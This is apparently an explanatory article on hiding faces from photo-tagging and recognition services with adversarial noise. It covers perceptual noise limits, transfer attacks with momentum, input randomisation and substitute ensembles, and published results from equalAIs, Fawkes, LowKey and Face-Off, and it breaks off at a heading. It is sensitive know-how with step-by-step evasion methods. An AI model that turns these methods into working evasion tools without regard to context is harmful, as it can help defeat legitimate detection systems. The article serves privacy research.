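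Suppose 70% of the face region is smooth and 30% is textured, and the gradient is equally strong in both. A limit of 6 everywhere has the same predicted effect as 3 on the smooth part and 13 on the textured part, since 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 13 = 6. The uneven version halves the noise on the smooth part, but its RMSE is higher, at about 7.5, and its PSNR within the region is 2 dB lower. It would therefore score worse on PSNR even if people found its noise harder to see.

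The attacker needs to estimate how much noise each area can hide. *GreedyFool* uses the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours, which is small on smooth skin and large in fine texture. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* supports a similar approach for coloured noise. It reports that people's thresholds for seeing distortions in the colour channels correlated fairly strongly with local variance and edge density.

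Other methods use a map of just-noticeable differences (JND), which is based on local brightness and texture and estimates the smallest visible change at each pixel. *AdvJND* (2020) combines such a map with noise from the model's gradient. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses JND models to set uneven limits on the noise in black-box attacks.

The limits can also depend on how fine the noise is. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) splits the perturbation into frequency bands, from broad blotches to fine grain, and gives each band its own limit, which takes into account screen brightness and viewing distance (for example, 60 cm). Allowing extra noise in the finest bands made the attack more effective without making it much easier to see. This extra fine noise may be less useful against a detector such as MTCNN, which shrinks the photo first.

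#### Penalising visible changes

An attacker can also add a penalty for visible differences to the loss:

maximise L(x′) − λ · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two images look, and λ sets the weight of that difference. *Demiguise Attack* uses a perceptual similarity measure for a similar purpose, instead of only limiting the pixel changes.

A good d is hard to find. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation can be almost invisible to people but produce a large pixel-by-pixel difference. Pixel measures also treat all pixels alike, although changes to edges and other prominent areas matter more to people.

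LPIPS is a learned measure that compares how a neural network responds to the two images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a version based on the network AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ability to see adversarial changes. It tracked their judgements better than the L2 norm did, even when the network was untrained.

One-step FGSM can't use a smooth penalty like this. Before the attack, the two images are identical, so d is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the penalty has no effect on the signs. An iterative attack can use the penalty from the second step onwards, once the images differ.

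### Why FacePoison uses 8 instead of 16

Zhu and colleagues halved the usual limit of 16 because people are more sensitive to changes in faces. The attacks they cite for the usual limit include Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack, so the limit comes at least partly from that team's judgement that noise up to 16 looked slight.

The volunteers who compared faces found noise much harder to spot at an epsilon of 8 than at 16, so the lower limit probably changes how the photos look noticeably, though it doesn't make the noise invisible. FacePoison could use the lower limit because its iterative attacks still defeated nearly all detection when they had access to the detector. Noise made for an unknown model may need to be stronger.

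People who see a shared photo rarely have the original to compare it with, so the noise is harder for them to notice than it was in these tests. An ε of 8 may go unnoticed in a busy photo on a phone. For a large, brightly lit portrait, 4 or less would be safer if the attack still works.

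## How can noise made on one model fool another?

Neural networks trained on similar photos tend to share weaknesses, so noise computed on one model sometimes fools another that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transfer. Noise transfers well between face detectors built on the same base network and usually poorly between others. Noise computed on several detectors together transfers to more models.

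### The steps of a transfer attack

1. The attacker downloads a public face detector, or trains one, to serve as the substitute model.
2. They compute the noise on the substitute with FGSM or an iterative attack, exactly as in a white-box attack.
3. They save the altered photo as an ordinary image file and check that the substitute no longer finds the face.
4. They upload the file to the service, whose model played no part in the calculation.

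The third step matters because an image file can hold only whole-number pixel values. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that several studies tested unrounded images, which nobody could upload in that form.

Other black-box attacks, called query attacks, change the photo a little, send it to the target, and use the output to choose the next change. Score-based attacks use the target's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks use only its final decision. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker makes the noise without querying the target. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues studied whether people could spot attacks on face recognition, but they used query attacks, so the attacks' high success rates don't apply to transfer.

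A query attack can keep trying changes until one fools the target, but this takes many queries. Some query attacks also need information that a service may not provide. Wilber and colleagues got boxes from Facebook but no scores, so they could not have used a score-based attack. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by sending photos to the target, recording its answers, and training a substitute to reproduce them. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, count this as a query attack because training the substitute takes so many queries.

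### How much the two models have to agree

The toy face scorer makes it easy to see how transfer works. Its weights were 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, and FGSM with an ε of 1 changed the four pixels by −1, +1, −1 and +1. Suppose the service uses a different scorer:

score = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 0.3x₄ − 36.2

The service's score for the same picture (100, 90, 50 and 90) is 0.8, so it reports a face. The substitute's noise changes that score by −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.9. The new score is −0.1, so the service no longer reports a face. The noise raises the score at the second pixel, where the two scorers have weights of opposite sign, but lowers it at the other three. Noise made on the service's own scorer would have lowered the score by 1.1.

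In a large photo, much weaker agreement can be enough. If the target's weights all have the same size m, and the substitute gives the right sign for a share a of the n pixel values, the noise shifts the target's score by

ε × m × n × (2a − 1)

At 50% agreement, the noise does no better than chance. At 55%, it has a tenth of the effect of white-box noise, so an ε of 8 does what an ε of 0.8 would do with access to the target. That is still about 120 times the typical effect of coin-flip noise on a photo of 600 by 800 pixels. (Real detectors aren't weighted sums, so this is only a rough guide.)

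### What makes two models vulnerable to the same noise

The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described offer one explanation. If a faint pattern in the training photos helps to predict the right answer, different networks may all learn to use it, and noise that reverses the pattern will mislead them all. Goodfellow and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which the same adversarial examples often fooled networks with different designs, or networks trained on different parts of a dataset.

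The most systematic recent test used deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is authentic rather than locate faces. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six base networks, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a network gets before its final task) and five sets of training images. They made noise with an ε of 8 on each detector and tested it on the other 59, which gave 3,540 pairs for each of two attacks.

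One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, slightly rotates, shifts and resizes the image at random while computing the noise. This table gives the rise in success rate, in percentage points, when the substitute and the target had something in common and were otherwise matched:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same base network | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
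| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The most important property to match varies by attack, so an attacker who can match only one has no general rule for choosing it.

Without such matching, attacks made on a single substitute usually failed against other detectors. Both attacks fooled the substitute more than 99% of the time, but their average success rate against other detectors was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

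Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one of many noisy versions of a photo worked. At least one did 64.5% of the time, even after they excluded substitutes that shared the target's base network or its complete set of manipulated training images. That left 60 or 80 versions of each photo, depending on the target. Somebody who uploads a single version and gets no feedback can't expect that success rate, but somebody who can test many versions first might get closer to it.

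Face detectors have often had much in common. In 2019, Li and colleagues surveyed 29 leading methods on the WIDER FACE leaderboard. The 23 best performers all used one of two general designs, with VGG or ResNet as the base network. A company's private detector may be built differently.

### Why transfer fails

An attack follows one model's gradient, including details that no other model shares. Li and Shao looked for such details in face recognition by mapping which parts of a face most affected each model's output. The maps differed between models, so noise that disrupts the features one model relies on may miss the features another uses. Li and Shao compared the maps by eye, so this evidence is only suggestive.

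Differences in how the two systems prepare a photo can also make the noise less effective. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) attacked a face recognition model with noise made on the same model, changing only the face detector that cropped the photos. For one attack and one pair of detectors, MediaPipe and OpenCV, the success rate fell from 100% when the crops matched to 22% when they didn't. When the detectors' roles were swapped, it fell only to 95%. Changing how the photos were shrunk had relatively little effect.

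A face detector receives the whole photo, so it doesn't have this cropping problem. But it resizes the photo, and often the candidate boxes too, so noise fitted to one detector's sizes may work poorly on a detector that uses different sizes.

### One face detector against another

Li and colleagues tested transfer between four face detectors on 909 photos from WIDER FACE. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN, and the others were PyramidBox and S3FD. The table shows their data utility quality (DUQ), or true detections minus false ones per real face:

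| Noise made on | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet101) | PyramidBox (ResNet50) | S3FD (VGG16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | −4.98 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet101) | 0.66 | −7.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PyramidBox (ResNet50) | 0.71 | 0.74 | −19.18 | 0.78 |
| S3FD (VGG16) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −9.40 |

Li and colleagues concluded that noise made for one detector barely affects others. That is fair for the two ResNet detectors, whose noise never lowered another detector's score by more than 0.15. But it understates the effect of S3FD's noise, which lowered the score of the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN from 0.81 to 0.02. Those two detectors have different designs but the same base network.

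In a second test, the attacker knew the target's base network but not its parameters. Li and colleagues retrained both Faster R-CNN detectors on a larger set of photos and attacked the new versions with noise made on the old ones. They also added a little random noise to the gradient at each step, so that the attack would depend less on exact parameter values. The scores fell from 0.84 to −2.11 for VGG16 and from 0.91 to −1.85 for ResNet101. Noise made on the detector with the other base network left the scores at 0.78 and 0.72. They don't report the same test without the random noise, so it's unclear how much that noise helped.

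### Four detectors together

To reach unknown detectors, Li and colleagues added up the losses of all four:

L(x) = L₁(x) + L₂(x) + L₃(x) + L₄(x)

One perturbation then has to work on every detector in the sum. They tried it on three detectors that had played no part in making it, and compared it with SSOD, an attack on general object detectors that they had adapted to faces:

| Unseen detector | No noise | Li and colleagues' noise | SSOD noise |
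| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet50) | 0.87 | −1.72 | 0.57 |
| SSH (VGG16) | 0.93 | −0.26 | 0.65 |
| SSH (ResNet50) | 0.94 | −0.47 | 0.66 |

These are large drops, but a negative score doesn't prove that the noise hid any faces. A detector that found every face and also reported 1.26 false ones per real face would score −0.26. Li and colleagues designed their attack to create false detections, so at least part of each drop comes from those.

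SSOD is closer to what someone hiding from a tagging service needs, because it only tries to suppress true detections. Its scores mean that the unseen detectors still found at least 57% to 66% of the faces. The comparison is imperfect because SSOD computes noise for each detector separately and then adds the results, which may be less effective than attacking the summed loss.

The three targets were also more like the four substitutes than "unseen" suggests. VGG16 and ResNet50 were both among the substitutes' base networks, and one target was another version of Faster R-CNN. A service built on a different base network would be a harder test.

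The noise that fooled more detectors also lowered image quality more. Photos with this noise scored 0.91 on SSIM, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the same photos with noise made on one detector.

### FacePoison's transfer results

Zhu and colleagues tested transfer with Ada-DIM++, the most elaborate version of FacePoison, at an ε of 8. PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD were all built on VGG16 this time. RetinaFace used a small version of MobileNet, and YOLO5Face used ShuffleNet, another lightweight network. These are the F1-scores, in per cent:

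| Noise made on | PyramidBox | DSFD | S3FD | YOLO5Face | RetinaFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| PyramidBox | 0.4 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| DSFD | 11.3 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| S3FD | 20.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 77.3 | 66.9 |
| YOLO5Face | 97.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 0.3 | 84.2 |
| RetinaFace | 97.6 | 98.4 | 96.4 | 89.8 | 0.6 |

Noise made on one of the three VGG16 detectors fooled the others nearly as well as a white-box attack. Noise made on S3FD cut PyramidBox's performance from 98.7% to 20.9%, and noise made on PyramidBox damaged DSFD even more than noise made on DSFD itself. FacePoison attacks the features inside the base network, partly because Zhu and colleagues expected these features to be less specific to one detector than its final scores.

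Both studies used PyramidBox, but with different base networks. Noise made on the ResNet50 version only lowered S3FD's DUQ from 0.88 to 0.78, while noise made on the version with VGG16, which S3FD also uses, lowered S3FD's F1-score from 98.0% to 8.3%. The attacks and measures also differed, so the base network may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits the pattern in both tables.

The noise was much weaker when the two detectors had different base networks. Noise made on DSFD cut RetinaFace's F1-score from 94.0% to 70.6%, which means RetinaFace still found at least 55% of the faces. Noise made on RetinaFace had almost no effect on DSFD, which still scored 98.4%.

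A mismatch between base networks can't explain that asymmetry, because the mismatch is the same in both directions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RetinaFace and YOLO5Face are too lightweight to produce noise that works on larger detectors.

Another possibility is that small detectors are easier to fool. Noise made on RetinaFace or YOLO5Face lowered the other's score by about 9 or 10 percentage points, but never lowered a VGG16 detector's score by more than 1.6. This could be because the small detectors are poor substitutes for VGG16 detectors when making the noise, or because they are easier to fool.

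Results from face recognition suggest that a model's size only partly determines how well its noise fools other models. In Li and Shao's tests, noise made on the small network MobileNet-V2 succeeded 64% of the time in stopping the larger ResNet50 from matching two photos of the same person, while noise made on ResNet50 fooled MobileNet-V2 83% of the time. But noise from MobileFace, which is also small, fooled ResNet50 89% of the time. An attacker would therefore do better to test several substitutes than to choose one by size.

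### One step or many?

The iterative attack is usually much stronger than FGSM when the attacker has the target model. For transfer, the order can reverse. Wang and colleagues made noise on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style photos, with an ε of 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table shows how often several image classifiers gave a wrong answer, in per cent. An asterisk marks a model used to make the noise:

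| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step FGSM | 49.2* | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Plain iterative | 99.6* | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative with momentum | 99.9* | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7* | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| Momentum and four substitutes | 99.4* | 100.0* | 99.5* | 32.2 | 65.3 |

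The plain iterative attack fooled the substitute model almost every time but fooled every other model less often than FGSM did. Each extra step follows the substitute's loss more closely, including details that other models don't share. FGSM takes one step, using only the broad direction of the loss at the original photo. FGSM noise made on ResNet-50 even fooled VGG-16 slightly more often than it fooled ResNet-50.

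Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar with handwritten digits. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM images made on it and 19.6% of those made on an ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images made on the adversarially trained one.

FGSM transferred better than the plain iterative attack, but adding momentum made the iterative attack transfer better than FGSM. FGSM's advantage over the plain attack may not hold between face detectors, where candidate boxes can change from one step to the next. Zhu and colleagues report transfer only for Ada-DIM++, so their results don't show whether it does.

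### Making the noise less specific to one model

#### Momentum

The momentum attack keeps a running total of the gradients and takes the sign of that total:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ) ÷ ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

Here ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it stops a single steep step from dominating the total. The constant μ controls how much of the old total remains, and is often 1.

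Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. The plain iterative attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With momentum and μ set to 1, the running total is 3, 2, 5 and 4. It stays positive, so the pixel goes up every time. Momentum keeps the pixel moving in the persistent direction despite brief reversals, which are more likely to be quirks of the substitute.

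#### Random changes to the input

A second method resizes and pads the photo at random before computing each gradient:

∇L(T(xₖ), y)

T is a new random change to the photo at every step. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions in the substitute stops working when the photo moves, so the attack has to find patterns that still work after small changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this raised the success rate from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT, a transformer with a very different design from ResNet-50, and barely weakened the attack on ResNet-50 itself.

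The same idea can help noise survive unknown preprocessing. Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of each photo, five cropped by different face detectors and four resized by different methods. This improved transfer by up to 27%. They attacked a recognition model, but someone attacking a detector could vary the input size similarly.

#### Several substitutes

Ensembles, or groups of substitutes, help because averaging their gradients weakens the parts specific to each model while leaving the part they all share intact. If the model-specific parts are unrelated, they partly cancel and shrink by a factor of about √K, where K is the number of models. With four models, they are about half as strong.

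Using four substitutes instead of one raised the momentum attack's success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, and on Swin, another transformer, from 28.1% to 65.3%. More complicated ways of combining models didn't reliably do better than simple averaging. Of the seven alternatives Wang and colleagues tested, only one had a clearly higher average success rate across all the models, and another was ahead by 0.3 percentage points. They still advise against simple averaging.

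An attacker with only one substitute model can train varied copies of it. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues started some copies from the original parameters and others from random ones, and saved versions at different stages of training. With an ε of 10, attacking all the copies together raised the success rate against a recognition model called IR152 from 5.3% to 35.9%. Adding small changes to the copies' internal features, chosen to make them harder to fool, raised it to 67.7%. The random-input method alone reached 18.4%. These attacks were meant to make one person match another, a different and often harder task than hiding a face.

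#### Robust substitutes

A substitute that is hard to fool can also produce more effective noise. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with robust versions trained on adversarial examples, using 2,000 photos and an ε of 16. Ordinary targets averaged 32.9% accuracy on photos with noise from ordinary substitutes and 26.6% with noise from robust ones. The gap was much larger for robust targets, which averaged 48.1% with noise from ordinary substitutes and 13.2% with noise from robust ones. One likely reason is that a robust model relies less on fragile details, so its gradient contains fewer quirks. The gain would be modest if a tagging service used an ordinary network.

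Noise from the best recent methods transfers much better between classifiers. One attack that Wang and colleagues tested, OPS, applies many random changes to both the input and the noise. Using ResNet-50 as its only substitute, it fooled ViT 90.6% of the time and Swin 96.3%. Transfer between very different networks can therefore be strong, at least at an ε of 16. FacePoison's results used an ε of 8, so a fair test of OPS on face detectors would start there.

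## Has this worked against a deployed service?

The closest published case is equalAIs, a 2018 project that generated FGSM noise with a small substitute model and tried it on commercial face detection services. The team reported success, but its written documentation gives no success rates. Later tests of commercial services are better documented, but nearly all of them measured recognition rather than detection. They show services failing to match a face to the right person, which can happen even when the service has detected the face.

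### The equalAIs project

Six people built equalAIs in Assembly, a joint programme of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. They wanted a public debate about consent to face recognition as much as they wanted a working tool. According to MIT Media Lab's *EqualAIs*, a short summary of the project, they also worked with the American Civil Liberties Union and others to request government records on US Customs' use of face recognition.

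The equalAIs tool was a web page where a user chose a photo and downloaded an altered copy to post on social media. Its project page describes a filter with three layers: adversarial noise, a visible "do not read" overlay, and a message hidden in the image data. The hidden message began "I do not consent to use of face detection on this image", but the team had not yet released a way to decode it.

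The README file in the equalAIs code repository explains how the team made and tested the noise:

1. They took Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, cropped the borders and shrank each photo to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. They picked 6,000 of these faces at random and added them to CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 photos in each of ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They called the result CIFAR-11.
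3. They trained a substitute model on CIFAR-11.
4. They ran FGSM on the substitute to lower the probability of "face".
5. They tested the altered images on the substitute, on face detectors running on their own machines, and on remote detection services.

This substitute differs from a real face detector in two ways that should make transfer harder. It classifies whole pictures instead of candidate boxes, and its task was easier. It could probably tell a face from a truck or a frog by crude cues such as colour and overall shape, while a detector has to tell a face from a hand, a neck or the back of a head. Noise that removes the crude cues may leave intact the finer ones that the detector uses.

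The README doesn't explain how noise from a model that takes 32-by-32-pixel images was applied to full-sized photos. The simplest method would produce coarse noise. If a face is 320 pixels wide and the program shrinks it tenfold by averaging, each pixel the substitute receives is the average of 100 original pixels. Backpropagation gives all 100 the same gradient, so FGSM moves them in the same direction and covers the face in faintly coloured squares 10 pixels wide. Enlarging a 32-by-32 noise pattern without smoothing it would give the same result.

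At the same ε, these squares would be easier to see than single-pixel grain, because people are less sensitive to very fine patterns. The attacker also chooses only 3,072 signs for the whole face instead of 307,200. But coarse noise would not average away if a detector shrank the photo.

According to MIT Media Lab's summary, the prototype succeeded in "attacking the major APIs' facial recognition classifiers". (An API lets other programs use a service, in this case by sending it photos.) The summary doesn't name the services, and it refers to recognition although the team built the tool to prevent detection. The project page includes a question about results, and the answer is an image. The text on these pages doesn't give the ε, the number of photos or a success rate for any service.

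Even a success rate would be hard to interpret without the detection rate for the original photos. Suppose a service finds 90 of 100 unaltered faces, but only 75 of the same faces with noise added. It misses 25 altered faces, but the noise accounts for only 15 of those misses. Showing that the gradient made the difference would also require a test with random noise of the same size.

The noise may not have been faint either. The project page warns that some adversarial attacks make "very noticeable changes" and lists poorer image quality as a drawback. So equalAIs is reasonable evidence that noise generated with a home-made substitute model fooled some commercial services in 2018, but it doesn't show that a small ε was enough.

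The team also acknowledged that the noise protects only photos that users alter themselves, not those that friends, employers or shops upload, and that it stops working if the service's owner notices the attack and retrains the model. On the page, the team argues that the tool would be useful for debate "even if it works only partially or briefly".

Three of the six went on to develop Cloak & Pixel, a successor project about consent to tracking, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly Project Fellowship Showcase* (2021) describes. The project's website includes the abstract of *The Broken Shield* (2021), a paper on the risks such tools pose to their users. *The Broken Shield* draws on US product liability, consumer protection and negligence law to recommend how toolmakers should explain those risks. The concern seems sensible because people who post an altered photo usually can't tell whether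 the service found their face. If they trust the tool, they may post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

### Two reported failures

Joey Bose, who developed the noise generator for Faster R-CNN with Parham Aarabi, discussed its limits with Fortune magazine. Roberts (2018), in *Here's a New Way to Trick Facial Recognition*, reported that the tool worked on systems trained on publicly available photos but could not defeat Facebook's system, which used the company's own data. The article doesn't describe a test, so Bose may have tried the noise on Facebook or only judged from how the attack worked.

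Bose suspected that Facebook combined several techniques. If the site ran several detectors and accepted a face that any of them found, the noise would have to fool them all. But Bose predicted that the tool would eventually work on Facebook too.

The other failure was Photo Ninja, a feature of DoNotPay, a $3-a-month app for chores such as contesting parking tickets. It was supposed to stop face recognition from matching photos. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition tools and defences for data and privacy protection* lists its methods as steganography (hiding a message in an image), detection perturbation and visible overlays, much the same combination as equalAIs used. Zack Whittaker, the security editor of TechCrunch, tried it on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face analysis service, and said on Twitter that it did not work.

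This was one person's informal trial, and the article doesn't say whether Rekognition detected the face, matched it to a name, or both. The result is still useful to weigh against the equalAIs team's claim, because the person who ran the trial had no stake in the tool.

### When the service finds the face but gets the person wrong

Researchers have published much fuller results for attacks on recognition. In August 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested Face-Off on Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Each service compared two photos and returned a confidence that they showed the same person. Face-Off is designed to leave detection intact, so a successful attack makes the service misidentify the person.

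The researchers made the noise on their own recognition models, then amplified it by multiplying every change by the same factor. In the main test, on photos of Matt Damon, noise from a Carlini-Wagner attack needed an L2 norm about 2.7 times as large to fool Face++ as to fool Rekognition, with Azure in between. When they resubmitted the same altered photos in August 2020, the attack still worked on all three services, though to varying degrees.

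They also tried 30 pairings of six celebrities. The table shows how often the correct person was among the top three candidates, in per cent, as they amplified the noise:

| Service | × 1.8 | × 3.4 | × 5.0 | × 6.6 | × 8.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | 96 | 78 | 54 | 40 | 22 |
| Azure Face | 78 | 34 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 95 | 75 | 55 | 40 | 35 |

At the lowest amplification, the services still usually listed the right person among their top three results. In a separate study, only about 40% of 167 people were willing to post at least one of the portraits they saw, which had noise amplified by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. The two tests used different noise, so their amplification factors are not strictly comparable, but the noise that reliably defeated the services was probably stronger than most people would accept in a portrait. People tolerated noise much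 more when the face was a small part of a larger scene.

#### Fawkes and LowKey

Two other tools, Fawkes and LowKey, alter the reference photos that a service uses to learn what a person looks like. The service should then fail to recognise a new, unaltered photo of that person. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes in 2020. Biometric Update's *New face-cloaking tool 100 percent effective against Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ in testing* reported the perfect score the researchers had announced.

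A harder test gave a very different result. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, note that the Fawkes team had tested commercial services with a gallery of only 50 images. They used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photos of 530 people, and added a million photos of strangers in the Rekognition test. They picked 100 people at random and altered all of their gallery photos. This is how often the services recognised new photos of those people, in per cent:

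| Gallery photos | Rekognition, best match | Rekognition, top 50 | Azure, best match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Fawkes | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Cherepanova and colleagues used Fawkes at its highest setting, but it barely changed how often Rekognition's top 50 matches included the right person. They argue that Fawkes assumes a service will train its model on each user's photos. In practice, high-performing systems use a large network that has already learned to compare faces, and look for the nearest feature vectors.

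LowKey is an iterative attack that pushes a photo's feature vector away from the original, with a penalty for visible differences. It attacks four recognition models at once, using both a slightly blurred and an unblurred version of the image for each, which makes the noise depend less on fine detail. It took 32 seconds per image on average, using one graphics card.

These are the best results for noise against commercial services, but they don't show that the services failed to detect the faces. LowKey's loss measures the distance between feature vectors, which a service can compute only after it has found a face. A missed detection in a gallery photo would also have caused a failed match, so the table can't rule out some missed detections, but LowKey isn't designed to cause them. The test also assumed that each protected person had altered all their photos in the gallery. Somebody with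 years of unaltered, tagged photos online has much less protection.

#### A trial on Facebook

The journalist Kashmir Hill tried Fawkes on Facebook's tagging feature in 2020, according to ABS-CBN News' *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*. Facebook tagged Hill in the original photos she uploaded but did not recognise the face in the altered versions. The article doesn't say whether Facebook still detected a face there.

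The noise was easy to see. One of the tool's creators had made the changes as extreme as possible, because Fawkes was not meant to hide someone in a single photo. Hill looked "ghoulish", Hill's three-year-old daughter seemed to have facial hair, and Hill's husband appeared to have a black eye.

Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police, ran a similar test on its own app. Its chief executive said that Fawkes did not interfere with the system and that altered photos could help improve it. Clearview had an interest in saying so, but Cherepanova and colleagues' results make it plausible that Fawkes did not interfere.

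A newer method, DiffProtect, generates a realistic altered face with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators. Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, misidentified DiffProtect's images, according to The Debrief's *New DARPA-funded AI tool can defeat modern facial recognition systems*. As with Face-Off, the reported success was in misleading recognition rather than preventing detection.

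### How the choice of detector affects recognition attacks

A service's face detector can also weaken an attack on recognition, because it sets the crop, and noise made for one crop may not work on another. Suppose a recognition model takes faces of 112 by 112 pixels. A crop 560 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of five, and one 672 pixels wide by a factor of six. The resizing then averages the same noise over different groups of pixels, and the eyes and mouth land in different places.

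Croft and colleagues measured this effect in October 2025. They used seven open-source face detectors and 3,000 celebrity photos, ten for each of 300 people, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The attacker and the target system both used the recognition model ArcFace. They tested LowKey and a momentum attack at an ε of 8, and TIP-IM at an ε of 12. An attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered photo with another photo of the same person.

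The table shows LowKey's success rates for some pairs of detectors, where the attacker used one and the target system used the other. Each pair has two results because the detectors can swap roles:

| Pair of detectors | Better direction | Worse direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dlib and MediaPipe | 99% | 96% |
| MTCNN and OpenCV | 94% | 66% |
| MTCNN and MediaPipe | 95% | 57% |
| MTCNN and Dlib | 96% | 53% |
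| OpenCV and Dlib | 97% | 23% |
| OpenCV and MediaPipe | 95% | 22% |

LowKey succeeded every time when both sides used the same detector out of these four. When the detectors differed, the largest drop in the study was 78 percentage points, for OpenCV and MediaPipe. More noise may help in such cases. For OpenCV and Dlib, the success rate in the worse direction was 23% with LowKey and 56% with TIP-IM, although the attacks differ in more than their ε.

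Croft and colleagues also found that noise meant for the recognition model, at an ε of 8, could accidentally disturb the face detector. The noise moved the detector's box, which is much easier than removing it. The shifted crop weakened the attack even when both sides used the same detector.

This study used open-source software rather than a commercial service, but its results make the success rates on Azure and Rekognition harder to generalise. A company could make existing noise much less effective, or occasionally more effective, by changing only its face detector.

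### Visible patches against detectors in real devices

Physical patches have a clearer record than faint noise of evading face detection on real devices. In 2025, researchers developed a black-box patch attack, meaning one that does not require knowing how the target detector works. They combined attention maps from several public face detectors. These maps mark the parts of a picture that most affect each detector's decision, and an unknown detector is likely to rely on the areas they have in common. The attack evaded face detection on smartphones, laptops and surveillance cameras.

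This supports the idea that face detectors share weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about ε. A patch can change a small area of the picture by any amount, and everybody can see it. It is also in the scene before the camera takes the picture, so it has to work from different angles and in different light, whereas digital noise is added directly to the file.

Any of these results can go out of date. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) warns that even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes. Noise in a photo has the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because the photo can stay online for years while the service replaces its detector and rescans its collection.

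### Which photo services could be tested now?

The main public evidence about how noise affects a real tagging service comes from the 2016 upload study, Bose's remarks in 2018 and Hill's trial in 2020. All three concern Facebook's automatic tag suggestions, which the company has since dropped.

Google Photos and Apple's Photos app still group faces, but nobody appears to have published a test of either app's face detection with small-ε noise from FGSM or an iterative attack. The closest result for Google is Face-Off's altered photo of Matt Damon, but that was a single photo tested on Google's image search, and the noise was meant to change who the face was recognized as.

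The tests on Azure, Rekognition and Face++ can't fill this gap. They mostly measured face recognition, not detection, and the most thorough ones are at least five years old. A company's photo app may also use a different detector from the ones other companies sell to developers.

A test on a photo app would also have to separate missed faces from unmatched ones. If an altered photo doesn't appear in somebody's group, the app may have missed the face, or found it and failed to match it. A photo in the right group doesn't prove that the app detected the face either, since Google may have used the clothes to group it. A developer service that returns a box for every face it finds would test detection much more directly, though the result would apply only to that service's detector.

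## Does the noise survive upload, and can the service defend itself?

A photo-sharing service usually compresses uploaded photos and may also shrink them. In tests on face detectors, the noise kept most of its effect after this processing, at least when the attacker had access to the detector. A program built to remove the noise reduced its effect much more. The service can also train its detector on perturbed photos, or rescan old photos when a better detector becomes available.

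### What compression, resizing and blur do

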